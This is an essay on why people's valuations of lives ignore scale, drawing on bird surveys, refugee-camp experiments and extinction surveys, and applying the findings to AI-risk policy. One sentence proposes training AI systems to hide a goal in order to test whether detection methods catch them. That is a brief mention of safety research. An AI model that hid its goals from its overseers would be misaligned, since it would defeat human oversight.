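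Suppose that each average payment in Atlanta was a fixed sum for the warm glow plus a fixed sum per bird. To get $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, the warm glow must be worth $79.92 and each bird about four thousandths of a cent. The birds then account for 8 cents of the $80 in the 2,000-bird group. Shoppers may have cared that much more about having helped than about the birds, but the attitude account fits the same answers without assuming they were so self-absorbed.

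Some critics of contingent valuation have in mind a warm glow that people get without paying. A survey takes no money, so respondents can enjoy feeling generous as often as they like. Bishop calls this the good feelings hypothesis and complains that it has no theory behind it. If good feelings were free, why did group 1 in Vancouver assign only $29 to disaster preparedness, when they could have assigned up to $136? One possible answer is that they had already had the good feeling and were now only dividing up the total. Bishop adds that the hypothesis shouldn't apply where respondents believe that their answers may affect a real decision and that they may really have to pay.

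### Testing the explanations

Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, tested the competing explanations in 11 experiments on embedding, insensitivity to plain numbers, and failures of the add-up test. Their results generally counted against the explanations that people think of the payment as a contribution, that they pay for a warm glow, and that they keep a fixed budget for certain kinds of good.

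They favour an explanation based on prominence, the tendency to focus on an option's most important feature and neglect the others. In the bird survey, the prominent feature is that wild birds are dying in oil, and people overlook how many. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, claims more generally that people often judge value by a notion of importance that leaves out quantity.

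This is very close to what Kahneman, Ritov and their co-authors found, who could also predict payments from ratings of importance. The disagreement is over whether respondents are making a mistake. They aren't if they mean to express an attitude, but they are if they are trying to say what saving this many birds is worth and answer by importance instead. Baron considers the pattern a bias.

The average answers of separate groups can't settle this, but showing people the other number might. Someone who meant to express concern should be content to leave her $80 alone when she learns that another group read about a hundred times as many birds. Someone who had overlooked the quantity should want to change her answer. The Herrin interviews came close to this test, because each resident priced three reductions in risk, and on average they offered more for the larger ones. When people can see the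 number change, they seem to think it matters. (They may also guess that an interviewer who asks the same question three times would like three different answers.)

People also respond to who caused the harm. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, respondents offered somewhat more when humans had caused a threat than when nature had. Baron counts this as a bias, because the loss is the same whether a bird dies in an oil pond or a storm. But it makes sense as an attitude, since people are angrier about harm that somebody did, and a sum of money can express anger as well as concern. This supports the attitude account as a description of how people answer, and it gives more reason to doubt that their answers measure what the birds are worth.

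The form of payment also matters. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994) tested the contribution model in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people help when they believe others will suffer and feel responsible for preventing it. The theory explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. They suggest that people weigh both their own interests and other people's, and that the question's framing affects the balance. This makes it hard to explain all flat answers as contributions, because the Herrin households were voting on a higher water bill for the whole town, which is much more like a tax than a gift, and their answers were still far from proportional. Warm glow has trouble explaining those answers too, because the one experiment Bishop knows of on the subject found no sign that people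 get a warm glow from paying taxes.

Some embedding effects have nothing to do with good causes. Bishop cites an experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which people paid real money for restaurant vouchers, and one by Clark and Friesen with orange juice, pens and a disposable camera. Both found that the value of an item depended on whether people priced it alone or within a bundle. Moral satisfaction can't explain this, because people don't get it from buying such things for themselves. When Clark and Friesen told participants that the goods would go to charity, the effect disappeared. But these experiments varied the order and bundling of a few goods, and didn't ask anyone to price a hundred times as much of the same good. They are therefore stronger evidence against explaining the $14 and the $123 by moral satisfaction than against explaining the $80 and the $88 that way.

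The bird survey is also less typical than its fame suggests. Bishop cites two reviews of studies that tested for scope, one by Carson (1997) and one by Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012). Desvousges also led the bird survey. Both reviews show that many studies passed. But Herrin also passed, and economists still argue about whether the increases in such surveys are large enough.

The attitude account fits the evidence best where people see one number, have no feel for whether it is large, and can name any sum they like. It does worse with taxes and where people can compare quantities. Probably most answers are a mixture, in which people first decide how strongly they feel and then adjust a little for the numbers. (They may also stop at the most they think anyone could owe, however many birds are dying.)

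### How good a reason it is

People can reasonably express concern in amounts that don't grow with the number of victims. A town may hold a minute's silence for one dead firefighter and for the dead of a war without implying that the losses are equal. If the Atlanta shoppers were similarly using dollars to express concern, they were not being irrational.

But the argument from attitudes supports only the claim that flat answers are sensible expressions of an attitude, not that they are accurate valuations. If $80 means "this is bad and somebody should fix it", then it doesn't mean that saving 2,000 birds is worth $80, and a court can't multiply it by the number of households to work out what an oil company owes. Nor can anyone use it to show that saving 200,000 birds is worth no more than saving 2,000.

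It also doesn't help someone who has to choose. Suppose one of the shoppers really has $80 to give away and hears of two sets of ponds, one where nets would save 2,000 birds and one where they would save 200,000. She can express the same concern by giving to either, so expressing it gives her no reason to choose the smaller project, and if she cares about birds at all, she has a reason to choose the larger.

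Warm glow should be judged differently, because it benefits the person who feels it. Bishop argues that surveys should count it, on the principle that where there is utility there is value. This is reasonable as economics. If a million people would be happier for having helped, that is a real gain, and it may well be the same size for either number of birds. But this gain to people doesn't make the number of birds irrelevant, since a larger project would produce the same glow and save more birds.

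The glow also depends on the donor's belief that she has helped the birds. If she discovers that the nets don't work, she will usually feel cheated, which suggests that she wasn't paying only for the feeling. She wanted to do some good and was pleased because she thought she had. How pleased she felt is therefore a poor guide to how much good she did, and she would probably agree.

### Asking the public about extinction

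A survey on AI and extinction could easily repeat the Atlanta design. Suppose that one group of Americans reads about a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, another reads about one that lowers it by a full point, and both groups offer an average of, say, $100 per household. With about 130 million households, that comes to $13 billion for either policy. The smaller reduction saves 330,000 American lives in expectation and the larger one 3.3 million, so the same offer implies that a life is worth about $39,000 in the first case and about $3,900 in the second. Both figures are far below the $7 million that Shulman and Thornley use, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Americans value their own lives so little.

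More plausibly, $100 is what people offer for a cause they take seriously. The attitude account may fit extinction even better than it fits birds, because anyone who already rates a threat as the worst thing imaginable can't rate it any higher. A politician could still learn from the answers that people want something done about AI, and perhaps whether they care about it more than about floods, but not whether to spend $10 billion or $400 billion.

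Unlike the shoppers in Atlanta, these respondents would be among the victims. At $7 million per life, even someone who cared only about herself should value a 0.1 percentage point cut in her risk of dying at about $7,000, and a full point at $70,000. Few people could pay the larger sum, so limited means would bring the two answers somewhat closer together, but they would not bring both down to $100. The defence that people are only expressing concern for others is weaker here because respondents are also putting a price on their own survival.

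Probably the best defence of paying the same for a small benefit as for a large one is that the respondent doesn't believe the figures. In Atlanta, respondents would have had to trust one figure ninety times as much as another for their answers to be proportional, which was absurd for nets over ponds. A respondent asked about AI has to accept that a policy would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points rather than one, when experts' estimates of the risk itself differ by more than a factor of ten. She could reasonably ignore the difference and answer as though both policies offered "some reduction, if it works". Her flat answer would then be sensible, but it would reflect her doubts about the researcher's numbers and wouldn't show how much more she would pay for a larger reduction if she believed in it.

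Embedding would be a further problem. Only a small part of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package would go to AI. If people behaved as they did in Vancouver, one group might offer as much for the AI part alone as another offered for the whole package. People who had seen the full list might offer only a small fraction of that amount for the AI part. An AI safety group that commissioned a poll would therefore have an obvious motive to ask about AI alone. Since people also pay somewhat more when humans are to blame, they might offer more to prevent an AI catastrophe than an equally deadly asteroid strike.

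Some of these problems have partial remedies. Researchers could ask for a yes-or-no vote on a stated tax, describe other dangers the money could help reduce, and test whether a group asked about a larger reduction in risk would pay more than a separate group asked about a smaller one. If the groups still offered about the same amount, a government would have to take its price for a life from another source, as American agencies already do.

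## Saving 4,500 refugees in a small camp or a large one

The shoppers in Atlanta read about very different numbers of birds and offered nearly the same amount of money. Psychologists have also tried the reverse, keeping the number of lives saved fixed and changing how many people are in danger. People's answers then change, because they value a rescue more when it saves a large share of those at risk. Some will even let extra people die to save a larger share. Psychologists call this preference "proportion dominance".

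### Clean water in Zaire

In the summer of 1994, over a million Rwandans fled into neighbouring Zaire, where cholera was killing refugees in the camps. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes three studies, the first of which was run that summer with 54 economics students. Each student played an official in a small developing country, choosing between programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The other programmes would repair the country's roads or create jobs.

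The students compared helping each camp with the roads and with the jobs, on a scale from −6 (strongly against helping the refugees) to +6 (strongly for it). They never had to choose between the two camps. The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large one −0.20, so on average the students slightly preferred helping refugees to the domestic programmes when the camp was small, and slightly preferred the domestic programmes when it was large.

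That is a gap of only two-thirds of a point. A direct question at the end produced a more striking result. Although nearly all the students had just confirmed that the two programmes would save the same number of people, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 14 per cent preferred the large one, and 42 per cent had no preference.

In the second study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. The water would meet a further 45 per cent of the sick refugees' need in a small camp and a further 2 per cent in a large one. Each student judged eight cases, which also differed in how much help the camp already had and how reliable the plane was.

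| Case | Average benefit (0 to 8) | Would send the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Camp of 11,000 | 6.46 | 93% |
| Camp of 250,000 | 4.54 | 59% |
| Camp already has much of the water it needs | 5.73 | 77% |
| Camp has very little of it | 5.27 | 75% |
| Plane certain to work | 5.67 | 78% |
| Plane has a 60% chance of working | 5.33 | 74% |

The third study had 165 students imagine running a charitable foundation that could give $10 million to a new medical treatment. They learned how many people the disease had killed in the previous year, and then stated the smallest number of lives the treatment would have to save to deserve the money. About 65 per cent of them demanded more lives when the disease was deadlier. These are the medians for that group, with some simple arithmetic in the last two columns:

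| Deaths last year | Lives the treatment must save | Share of deaths | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% | $1,111 |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% | $167 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% | $100 |

Another 28 per cent required the same number of lives to be saved whatever the disease, with a median of only 100. They were therefore willing to pay about $100,000 per life, far more than the students whose answers depended on the size of the disease.

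The rising thresholds are partly excusable. The students did not know what such treatments usually achieve, and no treatment can save 60,000 people from a disease that kills 15,000. Someone who wanted to fund only outstanding treatments might accept fewer lives saved for the rarer disease. But a foundation that followed the medians would pay $10 million to save 9,000 people from the rarer disease and refuse to pay it to save 90,000 from the more common one.

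The same students then ranked three treatments whose results they knew. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000, the second 15,000 of the 160,000, and the third 20,000 of the 290,000. 60 per cent of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, 16 per cent ranked them by the share, and 24 per cent followed neither rule. (The preprint's text gives the last figure as 34 per cent, but its table shows 39 of 164 students.) By the median thresholds, only the treatment that saved 10,000 people deserved any money, but most students now ranked it last. At least 41 of the 107 students who had required a treatment to save more lives when the disease was deadlier must have done so.

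So people do pay attention to the number of lives when they can compare it directly. For *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, Subramanian and Cropper (2000) asked 1,000 adults by telephone to choose between pairs of programmes. The number of lives saved helped to explain most people's choices, along with features of the risk itself.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call their result psychophysical numbing. On their account, our response to each further death weakens as the total grows, much as we hardly notice one more candle in a bright room. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still sees "profound incoherence" in protecting a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk and neglecting it when it is one of many.

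### Giving up five lives for a larger share

Either programme saves 4,500 people, so choosing the small camp does not mean saving fewer. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) tested whether people would still favour saving the larger share of a group when it did mean saving fewer people. In one of his scenarios, somebody has released anthrax over two cities, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. It would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in one city, or 230 of the 920 at risk in the other. The 44 students in his first study saw both options together in five choices of this kind, and 48 per cent of their answers leaned towards the larger share.

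Bartels then asked another 70 students to make similar choices and to say afterwards how much each consideration *should* count. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the difference in numbers an average of 0.74 and the difference in shares 0.52. Forty-nine of the 70 rated the number as more important. Students who had leaned towards the larger share tended to admit that they had given the number too little weight or the share too much.

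This is evidence that many people regard their own preference as a mistake. But the students could have given the share no weight, and on average they gave it more than half the maximum. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference*, conclude that even on reflection people don't think a strict focus on numbers is always correct.

Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, looked at whether the preference comes from careless thinking. Students had to choose whether to send a single fire engine to a small house with 10 people inside or a big one with 100. Some read that it would save all 10 in the small house or 10 of the 100 in the big one. Across this and two similar scenarios about animals, they chose the larger share 62 per cent of the time. Other students read that going to the larger group would save 11 instead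 of 10, and they chose the larger share only 35 per cent of the time. In a second study, with different scenarios and participants recruited online, the figure was 52 per cent.

People who chose to save a larger share of a camp rather than more lives answered faster and did worse on tests of arithmetic and of the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. In a game where the aim was to draw a red ball, they also more often chose a tray with nine red balls out of 100 over a tray with one out of 10, even though the second tray gave better odds. So they did not favour larger proportions in general. Mata concludes that they had failed to think the problem through.

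These correlations don't show that the same people would change their minds if they thought for longer. Mata also found no reliable link with careless thinking when both options saved 10. So people who prefer the small camp when the numbers are equal could still be defended, and possibly also those who would give up a few lives to save a larger share of a camp.

### What a large share can tell an aid worker

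Respondents to a questionnaire can be told that a programme will save exactly 4,500 people, but a real aid worker has only a forecast. The share of the camp's refugees that those 4,500 make up may help her decide whether to believe the forecast.

The most obvious reason is that a large share can be a sign that a treatment works. Suppose a trial suggests that one drug prevents 67 per cent of deaths from a disease and another prevents 7 per cent of deaths from a more common one. If the patients who got each drug were a little healthier than the rest, that alone might produce a 7 per cent difference, but hardly a 67 per cent one. The second drug might save more people by the trial's estimates, but it is much more likely than the first to save nobody.

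An effect that is large relative to the camp is also easier to detect afterwards. If deaths in a camp typically differ from the forecast by 5 per cent of its population, the usual error is 550 deaths in the camp of 11,000 and 12,500 in the camp of 250,000. If clean water saves 4,500 people, deaths in the small camp fall by about eight times the usual error, which is too much to put down to luck. In the large camp, they fall by about a third of the usual error. Even if the water did nothing, deaths there would be at least 4,500 below the forecast about 36 per cent of the time (assuming the errors follow a bell curve). An observer who starts with even odds on whether the water saves 4,500 people or none, and then sees exactly 4,500 fewer deaths than forecast in the large camp, should raise her probability that it saves 4,500 only from 50 per cent to 52.

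This example somewhat favours the defence, because the error grows in proportion to the population. If the refugees' deaths were independent, the error would grow only with the square root of the population, to about 2,600 in the large camp, and a fall of 4,500 would be fairly noticeable again. But cholera spreads, so a bad week is likely to be bad for many people at once.

The same reasoning could explain some of the answers reported in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997). The study described one programme that would prevent all 25 yearly deaths at a highway interchange, and another that would save exactly 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads each year. When people compared the two directly, 51 per cent thought the interchange programme was more important and 7 per cent thought the national one was. If the interchange programme works,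 everybody who lives nearby will know within a couple of years. But the national total would vary by about 200 through chance alone, so nobody could tell whether the other programme had saved 25 people.

Meeting most of a need can also end the problem. A team that stops a cholera outbreak in a camp can leave and help somewhere else. If cholera is still widespread, the refugees they cure may catch it again. And bringing a little water to a huge, desperate crowd may start a fight over it, and people could die.

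These are all good reasons for an aid worker to care about the share, and when the forecasts are equal, even a slight doubt can justify choosing the small camp. Bartels's students needed only slightly more doubt, because 225 is about 98 per cent of 230. Someone who thought the promised result was just over 2 per cent less likely in the larger city could choose the smaller one and expect to save more people. In the ranking of medical treatments, putting the largest share first meant saving 10,000 people instead of 20,000. That would save more people in expectation only if the treatment for the rarer disease were more than twice as likely to work, and far fewer students ranked by share. This is roughly what we should expect if people were allowing for doubts about the forecasts, but the studies differ in many other ways, and people who simply liked large shares might also give them up when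 too many lives would be lost.

### What the students seem to have thought

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered the dangers of disorder and reinfection themselves. In the first study, one of the 54 students mentioned the risk of a riot when explaining which camp they preferred. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of those thought it was a reason to help the *larger* camp. In the second study, students marked down large camps by about the same amount whether the camp had 5 per cent of the water it needed or 93 per cent. If they had been worried about disorder or reinfection, they should have marked down the large camps with the least clean water the most, because both dangers should have been worst there.

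Those results also count against the idea that students mainly wanted to meet a camp's full need. With the plane's help, some of the large camps would have 95 per cent of the water they needed. If we combine the averages in the table, these cases scored about 4.8, while small camps that would still lack half their water scored about 6.2. Students gave slightly more credit for aid that came near the end of a crisis, but the size of the camp mattered about four times as much.

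The effect of the plane's reliability is perhaps the most awkward result for the defence. A student who used the share as a clue to whether the aid would work should have cared a great deal about being told the plane's chance of working. Yet cutting that chance from 100 per cent to 60 lowered the average rating by only 0.34 points, whereas moving the plane to a larger camp lowered it by 1.92. This may be partly because reliability changed only once, halfway through the questionnaire, while the camps changed from page to page. But the gap is very large, and the drop in reliability reduced the expected number of lives saved by two-fifths, while the move to a larger camp didn't reduce it at all.

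Another of Jenni and Loewenstein's scenarios comes even closer to isolating the effect of the share saved. Two pedestrians die each year at an intersection in Pittsburgh, and engineers propose barriers and a footbridge. Some people read that these were two of the four people who died in accidents at that intersection, and others read that they were two of the 112 who died in road accidents in south-western Pennsylvania. Bartels reports that the first description won more support. Both descriptions concern the same footbridge, so it is equally likely to work and its success would be equally easy to observe.

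Bartels and Burnett made an even smaller change, to how the victims moved on a screen. Their students saw figures representing the people or animals at risk, and then chose between saving a larger number and saving a larger share. For half the students, the figures walked on separately. For the others, they marched on together. The final picture was identical, but students who saw the figures march leaned more towards the larger share (0.56 against 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1). Bartels and Burnett's explanation is that we care more about the share when we see the victims as one group that we could save or lose. The study was small, with 30 students, but the marching gave them no reason to think that an antibiotic would work better.

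The best evidence on the other side comes from Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014), in *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions*. People in their studies were more motivated to help 56 victims out of 60 than 56 out of 560. The difference was associated with how much good they thought their help would do, not with how much sympathy or distress they felt. So people who favour the larger share seem to be thinking about usefulness. But they may think either that more people would probably survive or that the same 56 survivors somehow amount to more, and we can't tell which from their ratings of usefulness.

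The students had also read how many people each option would save, so knowing the share of each camp saved could add nothing to what they knew about that number. In the second refugee study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded the 17 per cent of students who believed that the plane would save substantially more people in the small camp, but kept the 23 per cent who believed that it would save more in the large camp. Those students made up more than a quarter of the remaining group, yet the group as a whole still rated the large camp well below the small one.

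A defender can reply that people may remember a figure without trusting it. Mata's participants had to accept that a fire crew would save exactly 11 people from a burning house and leave 89, which is hard to picture. People bring habits from ordinary life to such questions, and in ordinary life it is sensible to be suspicious of a programme that solves only a tiny part of a problem. This plausibly explains where the preference comes from. But a habit that serves us well when we don't know how many people we can save is no reason to save fewer when we do know.

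### Three percentages for one policy

How large an improvement looks also depends on the size of the group we measure it against. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that one can find a reference group of almost any size for almost any hazard. A disease that threatens only a tenth of the population but kills all of them kills as many people as a disease that threatens the whole population and kills a tenth. It would be odd to care more about one than the other.

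Bartels gives a real example from Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply made many people ill in 1993. The following year the city set aside $89 million for improvements, which included raising the parasite removal rate at its treatment plants from about 99 per cent to 99.999 per cent. Bartels calls the absolute improvement quite small, but the parasites that get through are the ones that make people ill, and their share would fall from one in 100 to one in 100,000. If illness is proportional to exposure, the improvement would prevent 99.9 per cent of it.

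In the extinction test case, a policy lowers the risk that AI kills everyone from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. If the policy prevents extinction, it saves 100 per cent of humanity. It also removes 1 per cent of the risk and saves 0.1 per cent of humanity in expectation. All three figures are accurate, so someone who judges by proportions could rank the policy above every other rescue in history or dismiss it as negligible, depending on which figure they use.

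The same 0.1-point cut also looks more impressive when the risk is lower to begin with.

| Risk of extinction before and after | Share of the risk removed | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9.9% | 1% | 8.2 million |
| 1% to 0.9% | 10% | 8.2 million |
| 0.1% to zero | 100% | 8.2 million |

Someone who cared about the share of the risk removed would pay most for the policy in the last row, although it saves no more people than the others. They would also value the 0.1-point cut least when the danger was greatest.

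Jenni and Loewenstein accept that some groups are less arbitrary than others, since one might reasonably be more upset by a disease that kills a whole family than by one that kills as many people scattered around a country. Humanity is about as natural a group as there is, so we may have a special reason to care about losing all of it, depending on whether the last deaths matter more than the earlier ones. But that reason would concern the value of what we might lose, not whether a policy would work.

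The defence from efficacy is more relevant to whether the 0.1-point cut is real. In the large refugee camp, the usual error was almost three times the effect the observer was looking for. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the estimates of the most and least worried quarters were at least 24 percentage points apart, 240 times the size of the cut. Nobody could detect the change by asking experts again. Waiting wouldn't reveal it either, because there is only one outcome to observe, and if humanity survives the decade, it probably would have done so without the policy.

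This is a good reason to want other evidence that safety work succeeds. An aid team in a large camp can't see its effect on total deaths, but it can count how many patients recovered after getting clean water. AI researchers could similarly train systems to hide a goal and check whether a new test uncovers it. Catching nine out of ten such systems would be evidence that the test works, though it might still fail on a far more capable system.

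The other worries about the camps also apply to AI. A safety test that catches some dangerous systems could do harm by making developers too confident about the rest, as aid to a camp could by starting a riot. And people who survive one decade may still die in the next, like refugees who recover and fall ill again. But if the risk stayed at 10 per cent per decade, a person whom the policy saved in this decade would still have a 90 per cent chance of surviving AI in the next, so this second worry makes only a limited difference.

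Someone who doubts that safety work succeeds should therefore lower her estimate of how many lives it saves. If she thinks the policy has a one in ten chance of achieving its 0.1-point cut and otherwise does nothing, it saves 820,000 people in expectation. At one in 100, it saves 82,000. She might reasonably conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere, and further evidence about safety research could change her mind.

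She shouldn't count the same doubt twice, though. A policy with a one in ten chance of lowering the risk by a full percentage point lowers it by 0.1 points on average, and that average already allows for the nine in ten cases where it fails. Shulman and Thornley's figure of one world in 1,000 is an average of this kind. A critic can argue that one in 100,000 is more realistic, which would mean 82,000 lives saved in expectation if the catastrophe is extinction. But a critic who accepts one in 1,000 can't reduce the 8.2 million on the grounds that the package will probably make no difference.

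Another person may accept that the policy would cut the risk by the full 0.1 points and still feel that going from 10 per cent to 9.9 is hardly worth the trouble. We could ask her about a vaccine that was certain to save 8.2 million people out of 8.2 billion, or one in 1,000. If that also seems trivial to her, she is making the same judgment as the students who valued saving 4,500 refugees less when the camp was large. If she would gladly pay for the vaccine, her objection isn't to the small share. She may object to spending so much on a policy that has a 99.9 per cent chance of making no difference, but she would need a separate argument for that.

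## Killing 99 per cent of humanity or all of it

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asks which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thinks the difference between the two wars is greater, because the first leaves some survivors and the second leaves none.

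Parfit's reason was the people who would never be born. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes the passage where he writes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He compares this whole possible history to a day, of which less than a second has passed.

If we leave those people out and count only the dead, Parfit's opponents are right. With 8.2 billion people alive, the war with survivors kills about 8.1 billion, and the last step kills another 82 million. The comparison is therefore a good test of the idea that each further life counts for less. Depending on the version of that idea, the last step can be almost negligible or very important.

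### What people say about the last step

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar question to the public in Britain and the United States. Their non-extinction catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

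Each participant read one of five versions. One was plain, one was about zebras, and in one people became sterile instead of dying. Another reminded participants to consider the long term, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The fifth described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which would come about unless everyone died. The table gives the share who thought the last step was the greater one.

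| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The American figure for sterility is close enough to the plain version's 19 per cent that chance could explain the gap. University of Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37 per cent choosing the last step in the plain version and 77 per cent when the future was happy. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 thought the last step was greater.

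Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. Their best evidence is the reminder, which roughly doubled the share who chose the last step while telling participants little they couldn't have worked out themselves. The happy future is weaker evidence of neglect because it changes the facts. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one thought extinction was worse. So someone could choose the first step in the plain version and the last step in the happy one without having overlooked anything.

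The majority's answer to the plain version isn't scope-insensitive either, because the first step adds four times as many deaths as the last. Parfit's answer has to rest on something besides the number of people killed.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked it alongside seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This again looks like the difference between separate and joint evaluation, although the two questions also differed in wording.

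In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent among those who considered only extinction. A 20 per cent chance of extinction means 1.64 billion expected deaths among people now living. The rest first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, and their median for extinction was 9.5 per cent. So people responded to scale once they had something to compare. Yet they gave extinction no higher priority over healthcare or education than the first group did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't raise its priority either. People may have fixed opinions about what matters most and then pick probabilities that sound reasonable. Or they may care more about present suffering,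 which the study didn't measure carefully.

### Nine times the deaths, twice as bad

Psychologists have a formula for the idea that each further death counts for less:

badness = k × D^b

Here D is the number of deaths, k is a constant, and b is the exponent. Twice as many deaths are twice as bad if b is 1, but each death adds less than the one before if b is below 1. Slovic (2006), in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, compares this with brightness, for which some studies find an exponent of 0.5, so that a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. He thinks we would probably feel no difference between saving 87 people and saving 88 if we heard about the two rescues separately.

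The best-known exponent for deaths comes from an experiment by Summers, Slovic and others on how large people perceived the death tolls of wars to be. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report that it was 0.32. They explain this by saying that a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as great, but that is a slip:

9^0.32 = 2.02

So the larger war seemed about twice as great. For it to seem three times as great, the exponent would have to be 0.5, as it is for brightness. With an exponent of 0.32, a war needs about 31 times as many deaths to seem three times as great.

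When the experimenters gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99. If two wars each last 1,000 days and kill 100,000 and 900,000 people, the second seems twice as great when described by total deaths, but almost nine times as great when described by deaths per day. This makes it hard to treat the 0.32 as a considered opinion about what lives are worth, because nobody thinks dividing a war's death toll by its length makes the war worse. Moreover, the question was about how great a war seemed. A person could perceive two huge tolls as similar and still pay far more to prevent the larger one.

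Olivola, a psychologist, developed a plausible explanation of the curve with Namika Sagara. In the British Academy Review (2010), he suggests that we judge a death toll by its rank among the tolls we remember. Suppose a newspaper reader remembers 100 disasters, of which 90 killed fewer than 100 people and 99 killed fewer than 10,000. A disaster that kills 100 people ranks above 90 of them, and one that kills 10,000 ranks above 99, so a toll a hundred times as large ranks only slightly higher. Because small disasters are much more common than large ones, most people's memories will produce a curve of this shape.

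If this is right, people who often hear about mass deaths should be better at telling large tolls apart. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States, and found that the curve flattened more in Japan and the United States, where large disasters are rarer. Four countries are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. But the account also explains why people who heard only about the deaths of 99 per cent of humanity would probably respond much like people who heard only about the deaths of everyone. Both tolls are far above any they have heard of before, so both rank at the top.

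Olivola's account doesn't justify scope-insensitive judgments, though. A woman in Tokyo shouldn't value the last million lives less than a woman in Jakarta does just because she has read about fewer earthquakes.

There can be good reasons to *feel* less as the numbers grow. Slovic mentions the aid workers who went into Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the bombs, and the hospital staff who treated Covid patients. They had to become numb to do their jobs. But their numbness was useful because it let them go on helping people. A nurse who is too numb to cry over her twentieth patient still has every reason to treat him.

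Numbness is more dangerous in people who plan the deaths. Slovic takes an example from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with American nuclear strategists in the 1960s. When hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs, the war plan's expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Ellsberg, nobody had judged the increase necessary. The planners had kept the same targets but switched to more powerful bombs. With an exponent of 0.32, a toll 13 times as large would have seemed little more than twice as bad.

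Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues object to the curve itself because "a life is a life". If a programme saves 200 people, it shouldn't matter which hundred it saves first. On the flattening curve, the second hundred add less value than the first, but any of the 200 could have been in either group and each had a whole life to lose. A defender of the curve has to say that the value belongs to the total and not to any of the people in it, which is strange, though not contradictory.

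### Counting the dead or counting the living

Someone who accepts the exponent still has to decide whether to apply it to the number of people dead or the number still alive. The first death is the worst and the last hardly matters if it applies to the dead, but the last death is the worst if it applies to the living.

If we apply the exponent of 0.32 to deaths, killing 99 per cent of humanity is 0.99^0.32, or 99.7 per cent, as bad as killing everyone. Killing the last 1 per cent then accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the total loss, compared with 1 per cent if every death counts equally. If the value of humanity is instead the square root of the number of people alive, a tenth of the value remains when 1 per cent survive, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. Killing the survivors then accounts for 10 per cent of the loss, over 30 times as much as on the first calculation.

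| How lives count | Share of the loss in the last 1% of deaths | Share in the last 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Badness is deaths to the power 0.32 | 0.3% | 7% |
| Every death counts equally | 1% | 20% |
| Value is the square root of the number alive | 10% | 45% |
| Value is the number alive to the power 0.32 | 23% | 60% |

The right-hand column matches the question Schubert and colleagues asked. The first three ways of counting all make the first step greater, so the majority's answer doesn't show which of them, if any, people had in mind. The last row makes the final step greater without giving any weight to future people. The same method gives Parfit's answer for a war that kills 99 per cent only if the exponent on the number alive is below about 0.15.

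One reason to consider how many people would be left alive is that the last members of a group have to keep alone what earlier members kept going together. Losing one of a language's last two speakers is worse for the language than losing one of a million. Slovic accepts a version of this for people. He thinks the right way to value lives could be either to count every death equally or to give further deaths more weight when they would wipe out a group or a species.

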